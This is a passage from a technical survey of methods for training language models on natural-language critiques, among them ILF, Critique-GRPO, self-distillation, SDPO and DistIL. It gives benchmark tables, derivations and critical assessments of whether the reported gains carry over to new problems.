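The simplest remedy is to delete the critique from the prompt before training. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) did this with summaries of Reddit posts. A model wrote a summary, the researchers wrote feedback on it, and the model produced 20 revisions. The researchers used a text-embedding model to pick the revision closest in meaning to the feedback, then fine-tuned GPT-3 to write that revision given only the post. After training on 100 pieces of feedback, the model wrote summaries that evaluators preferred to the Reddit users' summaries 51% of the time. The figure was 44% for a model trained on the unrevised summaries. With 100 test posts, each figure has a standard error of five percentage points.

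Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) reported more modest results from a larger study, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. They named the method Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF) and collected 5,000 pieces of feedback from paid annotators. Choosing the revision most similar to the feedback now worked no better than choosing at random, probably because the annotators, unlike the researchers, often didn't describe what the ideal summary would contain. They instead asked a language model whether each revision had incorporated the feedback, and trained on the best-scoring revision $x_1^*$ for each post $c$ by maximising $\log \pi(x_1^*\mid c)$. They derive this rule as an approximation to a distribution that favours high-reward summaries, which connects ILF to reinforcement learning. The derivation assumes that all the sampled revisions are equally likely,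 which they justify by the quality of human feedback.

Evaluators preferred ILF's summaries to newly written, higher-quality human summaries 31.3% of the time. The rate was 28.9% for fine-tuning directly on human summaries and 27.3% for fine-tuning on the model's original, unrevised summaries. The standard errors are 1.7 points, so this is only weak evidence that ILF beats fine-tuning on human summaries. With only 100 pieces of feedback, ILF did worse than the model that wrote the original summaries. It reached rough parity with people (50.8%) only when the team generated 64 summaries per post and picked the best with a separate model trained on human preferences.

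The researchers also measured how much the feedback improved the training data. Evaluators preferred revisions to the originals 59.4% of the time when the model had only an instruction to improve the summary, 63.9% when it had feedback, and 69.1% when the researchers also selected the best of five revisions. The instruction alone therefore produced about half of the improvement.

Feedback seems to matter more for code. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (2023) reports that ILF raised a 6-billion-parameter model's success rate on basic Python problems by 10 percentage points, a relative gain of 38%. Feedback from people worked far better than feedback from a language model. Revisions were less reliable when the feedback described several bugs at once.

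### Training on the feedback itself

ILF uses a critique to produce a better answer, then discards the critique and every attempt that stayed bad. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the bad attempts as training data. Each training example contains the feedback, then the task, then the attempt that received the feedback, so the model learns to write answers that match the feedback. It should write faulty code after "crashes on an empty list" and good code after "correct and concise". To get a good answer, the user puts praise in the prompt.

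Luo and colleagues call the result a feedback-conditional policy. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $p_{\text{env}}(c\mid x,o)$ is the probability that the critic gives feedback $c$ on answer $o$, the ideal policy follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(o\mid x,c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid x)\; p_{\text{env}}(c\mid x,o).$$

Suppose the coding agent writes a correct `average_order` with probability 0.25. The critic gives the comment "correct and concise" to 80% of correct versions and 10% of faulty ones. A version with this comment is then correct with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.075), or about 73%. Training needs only pairs of answers and comments, so nobody has to convert the comments to numbers.

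By itself, this first stage raised the average of Qwen2.5-7B on five mathematics benchmarks only from 27.0% to 28.8%, while fine-tuning on correct answers alone gave 30.4%. Luo and colleagues then added an online stage. The model answers new questions with praise in its prompt, a critic (GPT-5-nano) comments on the answers, and the model trains on each answer paired with the critic's comment. If the critic complains about an answer, the model learns to associate that answer with the complaint instead of the praise in the prompt. The average rose to 38.7%, against 38.4% for GRPO using numerical scores from the same critic.

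The model had learned to respond to the comments. On the benchmark MATH500, it scored 68.5% with a fully positive comment in the prompt and 17.1% with a fully negative one, so training on bad answers didn't stop it from giving good ones. The method also worked with cruder feedback. In a less resource-intensive configuration, remarks in the style of ordinary users gave 32.8%, compared with 35.3% for remarks in the style of a professional reviewer.

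Despite the words "without scalar rewards" in the title, the researchers used correctness to choose which answers went into the first stage, and the critic's numerical scores to decide which comments counted as positive. Online training also created a feedback loop. When the praise included "concise", the model wrote shorter answers, the critic called them concise, and the answers kept shrinking until the researchers removed comments about length. The method matched GRPO on mathematics, which shows that words can replace scores as a training signal, but the extra information in the words did not clearly improve accuracy.

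### Adding revisions to reinforcement learning

Critiques can help more on questions where training on scores has failed completely. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary reinforcement learning until it stopped improving. It still failed all four attempts on 29% of its training questions. They then had the model revise these failed answers. It produced a correct revision on 7% of the questions when told only that its answer was wrong, and on 55% when given a step-by-step critique.

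Their method, Critique-GRPO, which first appeared in 2025, puts such revisions into GRPO's groups:

1. The model writes several answers to a question, and a reward system supplies scores and critiques.
2. If at least one answer is correct, training proceeds as usual. If all are wrong, the model revises them with the critiques in view.
3. A few revisions, correct ones first, join the original answers in one group.
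4. The model trains on the whole group, with the critique removed from the prompt.

Suppose seven answers fail and one revision succeeds. The group's average reward is 0.125, so the revision gets an advantage of +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. (Critique-GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation.) Without the revision, every advantage would be zero. The method also gives extra weight to tokens in the revision that the model gave a low probability, since these are the ones it has yet to learn.

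Across eight reasoning benchmarks, Critique-GRPO averaged 47.1% with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 42.7% for the best version of GRPO without critiques. With Qwen3-8B, the averages were 68.3% and 64.5%. Replacing the detailed critiques with only the word "incorrect" gave 44.6% and 66.0%, so about 40% of each gain required no explanation of the error.

Zhang and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time:

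| Version, Qwen2.5-7B | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.2% |
| Without the penalty for drifting from the original model | 42.7% |
| Plus one randomly chosen revision | 43.3% |
| Plus a preference for correct revisions | 44.0% |
| Plus extra weight on unlikely tokens | 47.1% |

The weighting brings the largest gain, and adding language feedback brings only 0.6 points. But the weighting applies only to revisions, which wouldn't exist without critiques, so the table doesn't show how much each contributes. For a theoretical explanation, Zhang and colleagues use Xu and colleagues' transfer eluder dimension, which measures how many attempts a learner may need. They argue that a critique that locates the first error greatly shrinks the search.

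A model's other attempts at a question can serve a similar purpose. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test on questions that four simple retries never solved. Showing the model its other attempts raised the success rate from zero to 18.8%, critiques from a much larger model raised it to 27.6%, and both together raised it to 30.4%.

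### Distilling the second attempt

Song and colleagues give the fullest treatment of how feedback can improve first answers, a problem they call RL from Text Feedback. A critic is available during training but not afterwards, and the goal is to raise $J_{\text{single}}$. Their first method is a form of self-distillation in which the model that sees the critique is the feedback-conditioned teacher.

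For each task, the model writes eight first attempts. The critic comments on each in under 200 words and ends with a verdict, and the model writes a second attempt. Its instructions are to write a fresh solution that never mentions the critique or the earlier attempt. Otherwise the student would learn to refer to a critique that isn't there. Training then changes the weights in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r_1^i - b_0\right)\nabla\log\pi(y_1^i\mid x_0), \qquad b_0=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_0^j .$$

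The gradient $\nabla\log\pi(y_1^i\mid x_0)$ is the change in weights that would make the second attempt more probable given only the original task. The bracket sets the size of the update and whether it raises or lowers that probability. Song and colleagues add this update to ordinary two-attempt reinforcement learning, so the model still learns to revise.

The unusual part is the baseline $b_0$, which is the average reward of the *first* attempts. GRPO would use the average of the second attempts, since those are the answers in training. But GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all the same. When each second attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of this is

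$$p^N + (1-p)^N.$$

With a 95% success rate per sample, the chance that all eight samples succeed is about 66%. At 99%, it is 92%. The student learns less from the critiques as they lead to correct revisions more reliably.

The first-attempt baseline avoids this. Suppose two of the eight first versions of `average_order` pass, and all eight revisions do. The usual baseline is 1, so the model gets no update. With Song's baseline of 0.25, each revision gets a weight of +0.75. These weights shrink as the first attempts improve, and reach zero when all the first attempts succeed. There is still no update if every first attempt and every revision fails, so the critic has to help at least one revision pass.

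A second problem is that the model generates the answers with the critique in its prompt but is trained to produce them without it. The exact correction multiplies each term by $\pi(y_1\mid x_0)/\pi(y_1\mid x_1)$, the answer's probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. Over a long answer, small differences at each token multiply. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools, the natural logarithms of the two probabilities differed by an average of 142, which is a factor of about $10^{62}$. Training was unstable even with limits on the size of the correction, so Song and colleagues left the correction out. Their proof that the baseline introduces no bias requires the correction, so it doesn't cover the algorithm they recommend. In effect, that algorithm trains the student to imitate revisions that score above its current average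 and avoid those that score below it.

If $b_0$ is zero, the rule reduces to training only on correct revisions, similar to ILF. This did worse than self-distillation in their experiments because the model learned nothing from failed revisions. SDPO (Hübotter et al.) also uses a feedback-conditioned teacher, but the teacher grades the first attempt token by token instead of writing a second one.

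### Predicting the critique

Song's second method, feedback modelling, trains the model to write the critic's comments. The model sees the task, its own attempt and a request for a critique, and the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{FM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(c_0 \mid x_0, y_0, \text{request for a critique})\right].$$

The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the words the critic used. Training treats the attempt as fixed, so the model can't lower the loss by writing answers that are easy to criticise. Song and colleagues multiply this loss by a weight $\lambda$ and subtract it from the ordinary two-attempt objective.

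The idea of training a model to predict feedback goes back to Weston's learner, which learned correct answers by predicting a teacher's replies. Training only on this prediction can badly hurt performance. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B only to predict the brief, general comments in their data, its average mathematics score fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. Song's model also trains on the task itself, and its critic identifies specific mistakes.

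Feedback modelling also lets the model critique its own answers after training. In tests with up to five rounds of self-critique, it improved more than a model trained only on rewards, including rewards for useful self-critiques. Most of the improvement came in the first few rounds.

### Results on first attempts

Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, with critiques from Qwen3-235B. The scores below are all from first attempts without feedback. The mathematics rows are labeled by the set of training problems (DAPO or DeepMath). A language model graded the writing.

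| Test | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
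| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 (DeepMath) | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| LitBench, stories (1–10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (1–10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

On all three puzzles, both methods more than doubled the accuracy of one-attempt GRPO, although two-attempt GRPO did almost as well on Binary Matrix. The gains in mathematics were much smaller, at 2 to 8 points on MATH500 and at most one more correct answer out of 30 on AIME. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the tests resemble the training data. A program generated the puzzles, and the 200 test puzzles were of the same kind as the 19,800 used in training, while the mathematics tests came from different sources than the training data. Feedback Descent, which edits the prompt instead of the weights, barely improved on the untrained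 model in the puzzles but beat GRPO at story writing, with a score of 8.25.

In one transcript from the route-finding puzzle, the model declared that no route existed. The critic replied that a move down from the second square was valid, and the model then found the route. In ordinary GRPO, by contrast, the model got stuck answering "infeasible" to every puzzle, and a score of 0 gave it no indication of what else to try.

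To test whether the explanations mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a single sentence stating whether the previous answer was correct. On Knights and Knaves and MATH500, self-distillation then did clearly worse on both first and second attempts. With ordinary two-attempt GRPO, the change made little difference to first attempts on Knights and Knaves. This fits the explanation that such training falls short because, without distillation, even a good critique has little effect on the first answer.

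The test shows that the content of the critiques helps, but some of that content is the solution. In the route-finding transcript, the critic listed every square on the way to the destination. It was also about 30 times the size of the student. The method may therefore work partly because a strong model passes on its answers, which is an indirect form of distillation. Song's comparisons don't include fine-tuning the student on the critic's solutions, which would help show how much of the gain comes from those answers. The source of the gains may not matter to users who have access to a strong critic, but it affects whether the gains would carry over to frontier models, which have no stronger model to learn from.

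Later work focuses on the critic. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) reports that critiques from a fixed model speed up early training, but that accuracy on the training tasks soon levels off at about 0.5, compared with 0.4 for GRPO. It proposes training the critic too, based on how much its comments improve the other model. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) applies a method related to self-distillation to the simulation of human behaviour, where feedback is subjective and no program can check the answer. A judge first turns the feedback into a written reflection, which the teacher sees instead of the raw comments.

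### Why might predicting critiques improve the answers?

Song and colleagues offer a two-part mathematical explanation of why learning to write critiques such as "line 12 divides by zero" should help a model write line 12 correctly.

The first concerns tasks where success is rare. With pass/fail rewards, in the simplest policy gradient method, a failed attempt contributes nothing to the estimated gradient. If a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of attempts succeed, the signal-to-noise ratio in any direction is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon_0}$, and the learner needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon_0$ attempts to tell which way to change the weights. The untrained model solved 0.1% of Binary Matrix puzzles, so it would need roughly 1,000 attempts. With 256 first attempts per training step, as in Song's experiments, it would succeed about once every four steps. However, every failed attempt comes with a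 critique that the model can be trained to predict.

The second part would apply even with unlimited data. A model's representation is the set of internal numbers with which it summarises a task and an attempt. Changing the weights in some directions alters the representation but hardly affects the probability of the successful attempts the model already produces. Rewards then give the model little reason to move in those directions, even if better answers require it. Let $\Pi$ pick out the part of a change that lies in these neglected directions. Song and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps of size $\rho$, reward-only training has moved the weights $w$ by at most

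$$\lVert \Pi(w_T-w_0)\rVert \le \rho\,\varepsilon_0\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\sqrt{s_t},$$

where $s_t$ measures how strongly successful attempts depend on those directions at step $t$. Both $\varepsilon_0$ and $s_t$ are small early in training. For feedback modelling, the expected squared movement is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Pi(w_T-w_0)\rVert^2 = \rho^2\lambda^2\left(T\,v + T^2 m^2\right).$$

Here $m$ is the size of the average push that critique prediction gives in the neglected directions, and $v$ is the variance of that push. The average push is large when the model's predicted critiques differ systematically from the real ones. Its effect grows with $T^2$, so it soon dominates.

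As a rough illustration, suppose the coding agent succeeds only on tasks where empty lists never occur. Rewarding these successes doesn't train it to represent whether a function handles an empty list, but predicting the critique of line 12 requires that information. Later training on rewards can then use it.

This is a plausible account, but its assumptions are far from real training:

- All attempts come from the initial model, although in practice the model's attempts change as it learns.
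- The probability of an answer depends on a simple weighted sum of the representation's components, and the weights in that sum stay fixed.
- Critiques belong to a fixed list of types, and the calculation uses only the gradient of critique prediction at the start of training.
- Critique prediction supplies a signal in the neglected directions.

The last assumption contains most of the conclusion, because once it holds, the formula for feedback modelling follows from adding up independent random steps. The theory also doesn't show that moving the representation improves the model, and Song and colleagues write, "We do not prove reward improvement here." A critic that commented only on variable names could satisfy the assumptions and move the representation somewhere useless. The theory therefore explains how learning to predict critiques could change the representation in ways that rewards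 do not, but not which critiques help. The results in the table are consistent with the theory, but also with a simpler explanation, in which the student absorbs some of the larger model's reasoning by learning to reproduce its comments.

*Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) removes the larger model from this process. After each attempt, the agent writes an account of what happened, based on the record of the attempt and any feedback on the outcome, and then trains on that account. The method needs no corrected solution or reinforcement learning, and it uses failures as well as successes. But nothing checks the quality of the accounts. A failed test can show that `average_order` is wrong, but the agent may still blame the wrong line and train itself to repeat that diagnosis.

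## Can a model use feedback to grade its own answer token by token?

GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, and Song's self-distillation also rewards or penalises a second attempt as a whole. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter and colleagues introduced in 2026, instead uses a teacher to grade each token of the first attempt. The teacher is the same model shown the feedback beforehand, and it only computes how probable each token is.

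### How SDPO assigns the grades

1. The model answers a question $x$ in the usual way. Call the answer $y$.
2. The environment runs or checks the answer and returns feedback $f$, such as an error message.
3. The same model receives the question and the feedback, and computes the probability of each token in $y$.
4. Training makes a token more probable if the feedback raised its probability, and less probable if the feedback lowered it.

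The advantage of token $v$ at position $t$ is

$$A_t(v) = \log\frac{\pi(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$.

In an example from Hübotter and colleagues, a user asks Qwen3-8B for a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes `return list(range(1, n + 1))`. The feedback is "Don't include n." A range in Python stops just before its second argument, so the fix is to delete `+ 1`. When the model rescored its answer with this feedback, most tokens kept nearly the same probability, and the changes were mostly where the range needed correcting.

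To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that after `range(1, n` the model gives the plus sign a probability of 0.90 and a closing bracket 0.08, and that the feedback changes these to 0.20 and 0.75. The advantages are then log(0.20/0.90) ≈ −1.5 for the plus sign and log(0.75/0.08) ≈ +2.2 for the bracket, while the tokens of `return list` get advantages close to zero. GRPO couldn't have rewarded the bracket because the model never wrote it.

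In this example, the original answer was reasonable, because most people would take "from 1 to n" to include n. The feedback reflects one user's preference, and training on it could teach the model to leave out the last number for everyone.

Training on these advantages amounts to reducing KL(student‖teacher) at every position, with the teacher and the earlier tokens held fixed. Researchers call this order the reverse KL and the opposite order the forward KL. In practice, SDPO tracks the 100 most likely tokens at each position and often uses a symmetric compromise between the two orders, which makes training more stable. The teacher's weights also have to change more slowly than the student's. In the coding experiments, accuracy reached only 36% when the teacher was always a copy of the student, compared with about 50% for teachers that changed more slowly.

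Rescoring an answer is much faster than writing one, because the model can process all the tokens at once. Hübotter and colleagues found that it added little time. In a review of the field, *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) report a larger slowdown for a closely related method, which took 20.6 seconds per training step, compared with 11.2 for GRPO.

### The first results

The main test was LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts.

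This gap could come from the extra information in the feedback or from the token-by-token grades. To separate the two, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so every token in an answer got the same advantage. This version still beat GRPO but did worse than full SDPO, so both seem to contribute.

They also varied the teacher's prompt. If another attempt at the same problem had succeeded, SDPO normally added that attempt to the prompt. The scores below were measured after 60 training steps.

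| Teacher's prompt contains | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error messages and test output | 39.9% |
| A correct attempt by the same model | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 44.5% |

Giving the teacher only error messages did no better than GRPO's final 41.2%, but giving it error messages along with a correct attempt scored almost six points higher than giving it the correct attempt alone. The main result therefore depends heavily on the model's own correct attempts, which aren't language feedback in the usual sense.

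SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size. It was slight for the smallest Qwen3 model, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with the older Qwen2.5-1.5B. This makes sense, since a model that can't work out what an error message implies can't grade its answer well. On science questions and tool use, where the environment returned only a score and the teacher relied on successful attempts, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. SDPO's answers were less than a third as long. In one chemistry example, the SDPO model answered correctly in 764 tokens, while the GRPO model wrote 5,549, including "Wait" 25 times, and got the answer wrong.

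SDPO can also train a model on a single problem until the model finds a solution, since the model learns from error messages before any attempt succeeds. The hardest test used nine problems on which Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. To reach a 22% chance of a solution, SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as independent sampling or retrying with past feedback in the prompt. After 2,750 attempts, SDPO had found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for independent sampling and 35.6% for retrying.

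At least one of the methods had solved each of the nine problems, so these percentages are too optimistic for hard problems in general. More surprisingly, the feedback-conditioned teacher could hardly solve any of them at first, and its success rate on most of the hard problems was zero. A model may therefore be able to identify a bad token in a program before it can solve the problem itself.

### Does the improvement carry over to new problems?

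The coding result has a serious weakness because SDPO was evaluated on the same 131 problems used for training, though half of each problem's test cases were held back during training. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the original result in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* and then repeated the experiment with half of the problems kept out of training. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost over 200 training steps.

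| Model | GRPO, new problems | SDPO, new problems | SDPO, old problems with new test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 | +18.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 | +17.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +2.6 | −9.9 | +16.7 |

The last column shows that SDPO's programs for the training problems were usually correct, beyond just passing particular tests. But SDPO didn't get better at programming, and it wrote fewer distinct solutions to each problem than GRPO did. Even on the training problems, its early lead disappeared in the Qwen3 models after about 160 steps, twice the length of the original comparison.

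The science results were similar. After long training, models trained with SDPO and GRPO averaged 66.1% and 67.0% on their training subjects. But when Qwen3-8B was trained with SDPO on one science subject, its average accuracy in the other areas fell by 7 to 17 points, while training with GRPO raised it slightly.

Half of LiveCodeBench v6 is only about 65 problems, which makes memorisation easy, so SDPO might do better with more varied training data. The criticism doesn't apply to the single-problem experiments, where the aim is to solve that one problem. But for a coding agent that has to write functions it has never seen, this negative result is the most important evidence on SDPO so far.

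### A better teacher can make the student worse

SDPO assumes that a student improves by moving towards a better-informed teacher. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that the student may not improve even if the teacher earns more reward. (This Agrawal is not the one behind GEPA.) Their proof uses a question with three possible answers, and the table below shows a more extreme version. The last two columns show how each probability changes after a training step of small size $\eta$.

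| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | Reverse-KL step | Forward-KL step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.02 | 0.40 | +0.10$\eta$ | +0.38$\eta$ |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.01 | −1.05$\eta$ | −0.48$\eta$ |
| Bad | 0 | 0.49 | 0.59 | +0.95$\eta$ | +0.10$\eta$ |
| Average reward | | 0.265 | 0.405 | −0.43$\eta$ | +0.14$\eta$ |

The teacher's average reward is 0.405 and the student's is 0.265, yet a reverse-KL step lowers the student's reward. With $\eta = 0.01$, it falls to about 0.261.

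The reverse KL depends on ratios of probabilities. The teacher makes the mediocre answer 49 times less probable than the student does, so the step sharply lowers that answer's probability. The other answers gain the probability it loses, and each one's gain depends on how probable it already was. The excellent answer starts at 0.02, so it gains very little, and nearly all of the freed probability goes to the bad answer.

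In general, the change in expected reward $J$ is

$$J_{\text{new}} - J_{\text{old}} = -\eta\,\text{Cov}\!\left(r(y),\ \log\frac{\pi_S(y)}{\pi_T(y)}\right) + O(\eta^2),$$

where $\pi_S$ is the student, $\pi_T$ the teacher, and the covariance is over the student's answers. It is positive when the answers that the student uses more than the teacher does tend to be good ones. Here the three log-ratios are about −3.00, +3.89 and −0.19, and the covariance is +0.43. The formula assumes a natural-gradient step, which measures the size of a change by its effect on the output probabilities instead of on the weights.

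If the teacher stays fixed and the student can match it exactly, the drop in reward is temporary. Repeating the reverse-KL step lowers the reward to about 0.17 before it rises to the teacher's 0.405. This recovery isn't guaranteed in real training, because SDPO's teacher changes along with the student, training may stop early, and a model usually can't match its teacher on every question.

The failure can occur only if the teacher ranks some answers wrongly. If the feedback never raised a worse answer's probability by a larger factor than a better one's, the covariance couldn't be positive. Good feedback for SDPO should therefore help the teacher find the best answer without penalising acceptable answers more than bad ones.

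### DistIL and its guarantees

The remedy that Agrawal and colleagues propose, called DistIL, makes two changes. The first is to minimise the forward cross-entropy, $-\sum_v \pi_T(v)\log\pi_S(v)$, at each position of the student's answers. With a fixed teacher, its gradient at a given position is the same as that of the forward KL. A small natural-gradient step then moves the student in a straight line towards the teacher:

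$$\pi_{\text{new}} = \pi_S + \eta(\pi_T - \pi_S) + O(\eta^2).$$

To first order, the reward rises by $\eta$ times the teacher's lead over the student, which is 0.14 in the example. The loss needs only samples from the teacher, not its probabilities, so the teacher could be a person or a commercial model.

The guarantee covers a single small step, with the distribution of partial answers held fixed. It also assumes that some small change in the weights can move the probabilities in the required direction, which is reasonable for a flexible model. DistIL shares this one-step guarantee with the forward KL, even though the forward KL belongs to the family of divergences that Agrawal and colleagues present as having the failure. On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), a method that appeared within days of SDPO and shows its teacher a reference solution, already uses a forward KL with some clipping.

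DistIL's second change is to add a term that makes a token less probable when the cross-entropy at later positions is high. SDPO compares student and teacher at each position but doesn't penalize a token for problems it causes later. If the coding agent chooses a bad data structure in line 2 and this causes a problem in line 12, SDPO doesn't penalize the choice in line 2 for that problem.

Agrawal and colleagues show why this can matter with a two-step problem that has three possible first choices. The student cannot match the teacher after one of these choices. Training with an SDPO-style gradient leaves the first-choice probabilities unchanged and gives a reward of 1/3. Training with the full gradient lowers the probability of the choice where the student falls short from 1/3 to 1/5 and gives a reward of 2/5.

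The result depends on which choice earns the reward, though. In the example, a choice other than the troublesome one earns it. If the troublesome choice earned it instead, the full gradient would lower the student's score to 1/5. Cross-entropy is also high wherever the teacher is unsure, even if the student agrees with it perfectly, so the extra term can steer a model away from uncertain stretches of reasoning.

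DistIL has two further guarantees. The first limits how far the student remains behind a fixed teacher after $n$ rounds. Leaving out constant factors, the gap in reward is at most

$$\sqrt{\bar\sigma^2 HC}\left(\frac{C_0}{n}\right)^{1/4} + \mu HC\sqrt{\frac{C_0}{n}}.$$

- $H$ is the length of the answer in tokens.
- $C$ is the largest factor by which the teacher's probability for any token exceeds the student's during training.
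- $C_0$ is the largest KL divergence between teacher and student at the start.
- $\bar\sigma^2$ measures how much the reward varies with the teacher's random choices.
- $\mu$ is the largest effect on reward of one arbitrary token, if the teacher takes over afterwards.

The gap shrinks to zero, but halving it takes 16 times as many rounds when the first term dominates. If answers have 2,000 tokens and feedback raises the probability of a single token 1,000-fold, $HC$ is two million, so the bound gives no useful estimate of how long real training would take. The bound also compares the student only with its teacher, so a student that perfectly imitates a misinformed teacher would satisfy it.

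The second guarantee relates the loss to the chance of success. If $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities of answering correctly, then

$$-\text{cross-entropy} \le p_T\log p_S,$$

so lowering the cross-entropy of whole answers raises a lower bound on the student's success rate. For long answers this bound is extremely loose. With a cross-entropy of 100 and a teacher that is right 80% of the time, it guarantees a success rate of only about $10^{-54}$.

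In experiments, DistIL did somewhat better than SDPO. On LiveCodeBench v6, it scored 48.2%, compared with 46.7% for SDPO and 40.5% for GRPO, but this test followed SDPO's set-up and so has the same overlap between training and evaluation. On science questions with Qwen3-8B, DistIL averaged 76.1%, SDPO 73.0% and GRPO 71.1%.

A cleaner test used 738 mathematics problems that a small model had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. The teachers saw correct solutions, and the evaluation used separate competition problems. GRPO had no successes to learn from and left the models unchanged. On the 2025 AIME, DistIL raised Qwen3-4B from 50.3% to 55.3% and Qwen3-8B from 66.9% to 71.1%, while SDPO reached 49.6% and 68.3%. These are the best scores from the first 100 steps, which inflates the results of every trained method, and the AIME has only 30 questions a year. Still, they suggest self-distillation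 can teach a model something from problems where reinforcement learning has no correct answers to reward.

### Do the updates agree with the reward gradient?

According to the theory, a good update must point in a direction that raises reward. To check whether each method's update does, Adhinarta and colleagues estimated the weight change that would most increase success on new coding problems and measured its cosine similarity to the update. A value of 1 means the two point in the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. If the value is positive, a small enough step along the update raises the reward.

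| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.121 ± 0.011 | −0.167 ± 0.063 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.070 ± 0.042 | +0.013 ± 0.112 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +0.422 ± 0.091 | +0.062 ± 0.028 |

SDPO's updates were less aligned with reward than GRPO's on all three models, and on one they clearly pointed in the wrong direction. They were also almost identical from run to run, while GRPO's varied a lot. Self-distillation therefore gave a precise signal, as intended, but on these problems that signal was only weakly related to reward.

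The comparison may favour GRPO because the target direction was itself a GRPO gradient. All the measurements were from the start of training, and they predict the final results poorly. Olmo-3-7B had the most positive value for SDPO but lost the most accuracy on new problems. In mathematics, all 24 versions of OPSD that the team tested on Qwen3 models pointed away from the reward gradient, yet some later scored much higher.

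Those higher scores had little to do with the reference solutions. Qwen3 has a thinking mode, in which it writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and OPSD normally turns this mode on for the teacher and off for the student. With thinking mode off, Qwen3-8B averaged 19.3% on competition problems before training. After training with a thinking teacher, it averaged 33.1% if the teacher saw the right solution, 33.2% if the teacher saw the solution to a different problem, and 44.6% if the teacher saw no solution. When the teacher's thinking mode was off, all three versions stayed between 19% and 21%. The student was mainly learning to think at length, which doesn't require feedback.

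This experiment used full solutions to mathematics problems. The content of the feedback could matter more in coding, where an error message about a new customer's empty order list may contain information the model lacks. But the experiment shows that a rise in accuracy after self-distillation doesn't prove that the model learned from the feedback. Robert and Qader therefore recommend comparing every result with a version that uses random extra information or none. They also recommend testing models outside the Qwen family, because even random rewards can raise the scores of Qwen models.

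### What kind of feedback produces useful grades?

A reference solution is accurate but may solve the problem differently from the student. The teacher then gives a low probability to valid steps only because the reference words them differently or uses other notation. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, tested whether a critique that follows the student's own steps works better.

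The critic, a 32-billion-parameter model, saw the reference solution and the student's attempt. It copied the student's correct steps word for word, replaced the first wrong step with a correct one, and continued from there in the student's style. The student, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 282 competition-style problems. The table shows its results on 30 other problems, with 12 attempts at each.

| Training signal | Average accuracy | Accuracy of majority vote |
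|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail reward (GRPO) | 19.7% | 26.7% |
| Reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% |
| Step-aligned critique | 35.8% | 56.7% |

Plots of the token advantages suggest why. Nearly every token of a fully correct answer got a negative advantage with the reference solution. With the aligned critique, correct steps got positive advantages, and the negative ones clustered around the error.

What the critique quoted also mattered. If the critic quoted an incorrect step before correcting it, the teacher gave the *wrong* tokens a high probability, because language models tend to repeat text already in the prompt. If the critic wrote only "this step is correct" without quoting the step, the teacher favoured other wordings and penalised good tokens. For `average_order`, a critique that avoids both problems would repeat the lines that correctly add up the orders, then give a new line 12 without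 quoting the old one. The tendency to repeat the prompt may also explain why SDPO did worse on code when its teacher saw the failed attempt.

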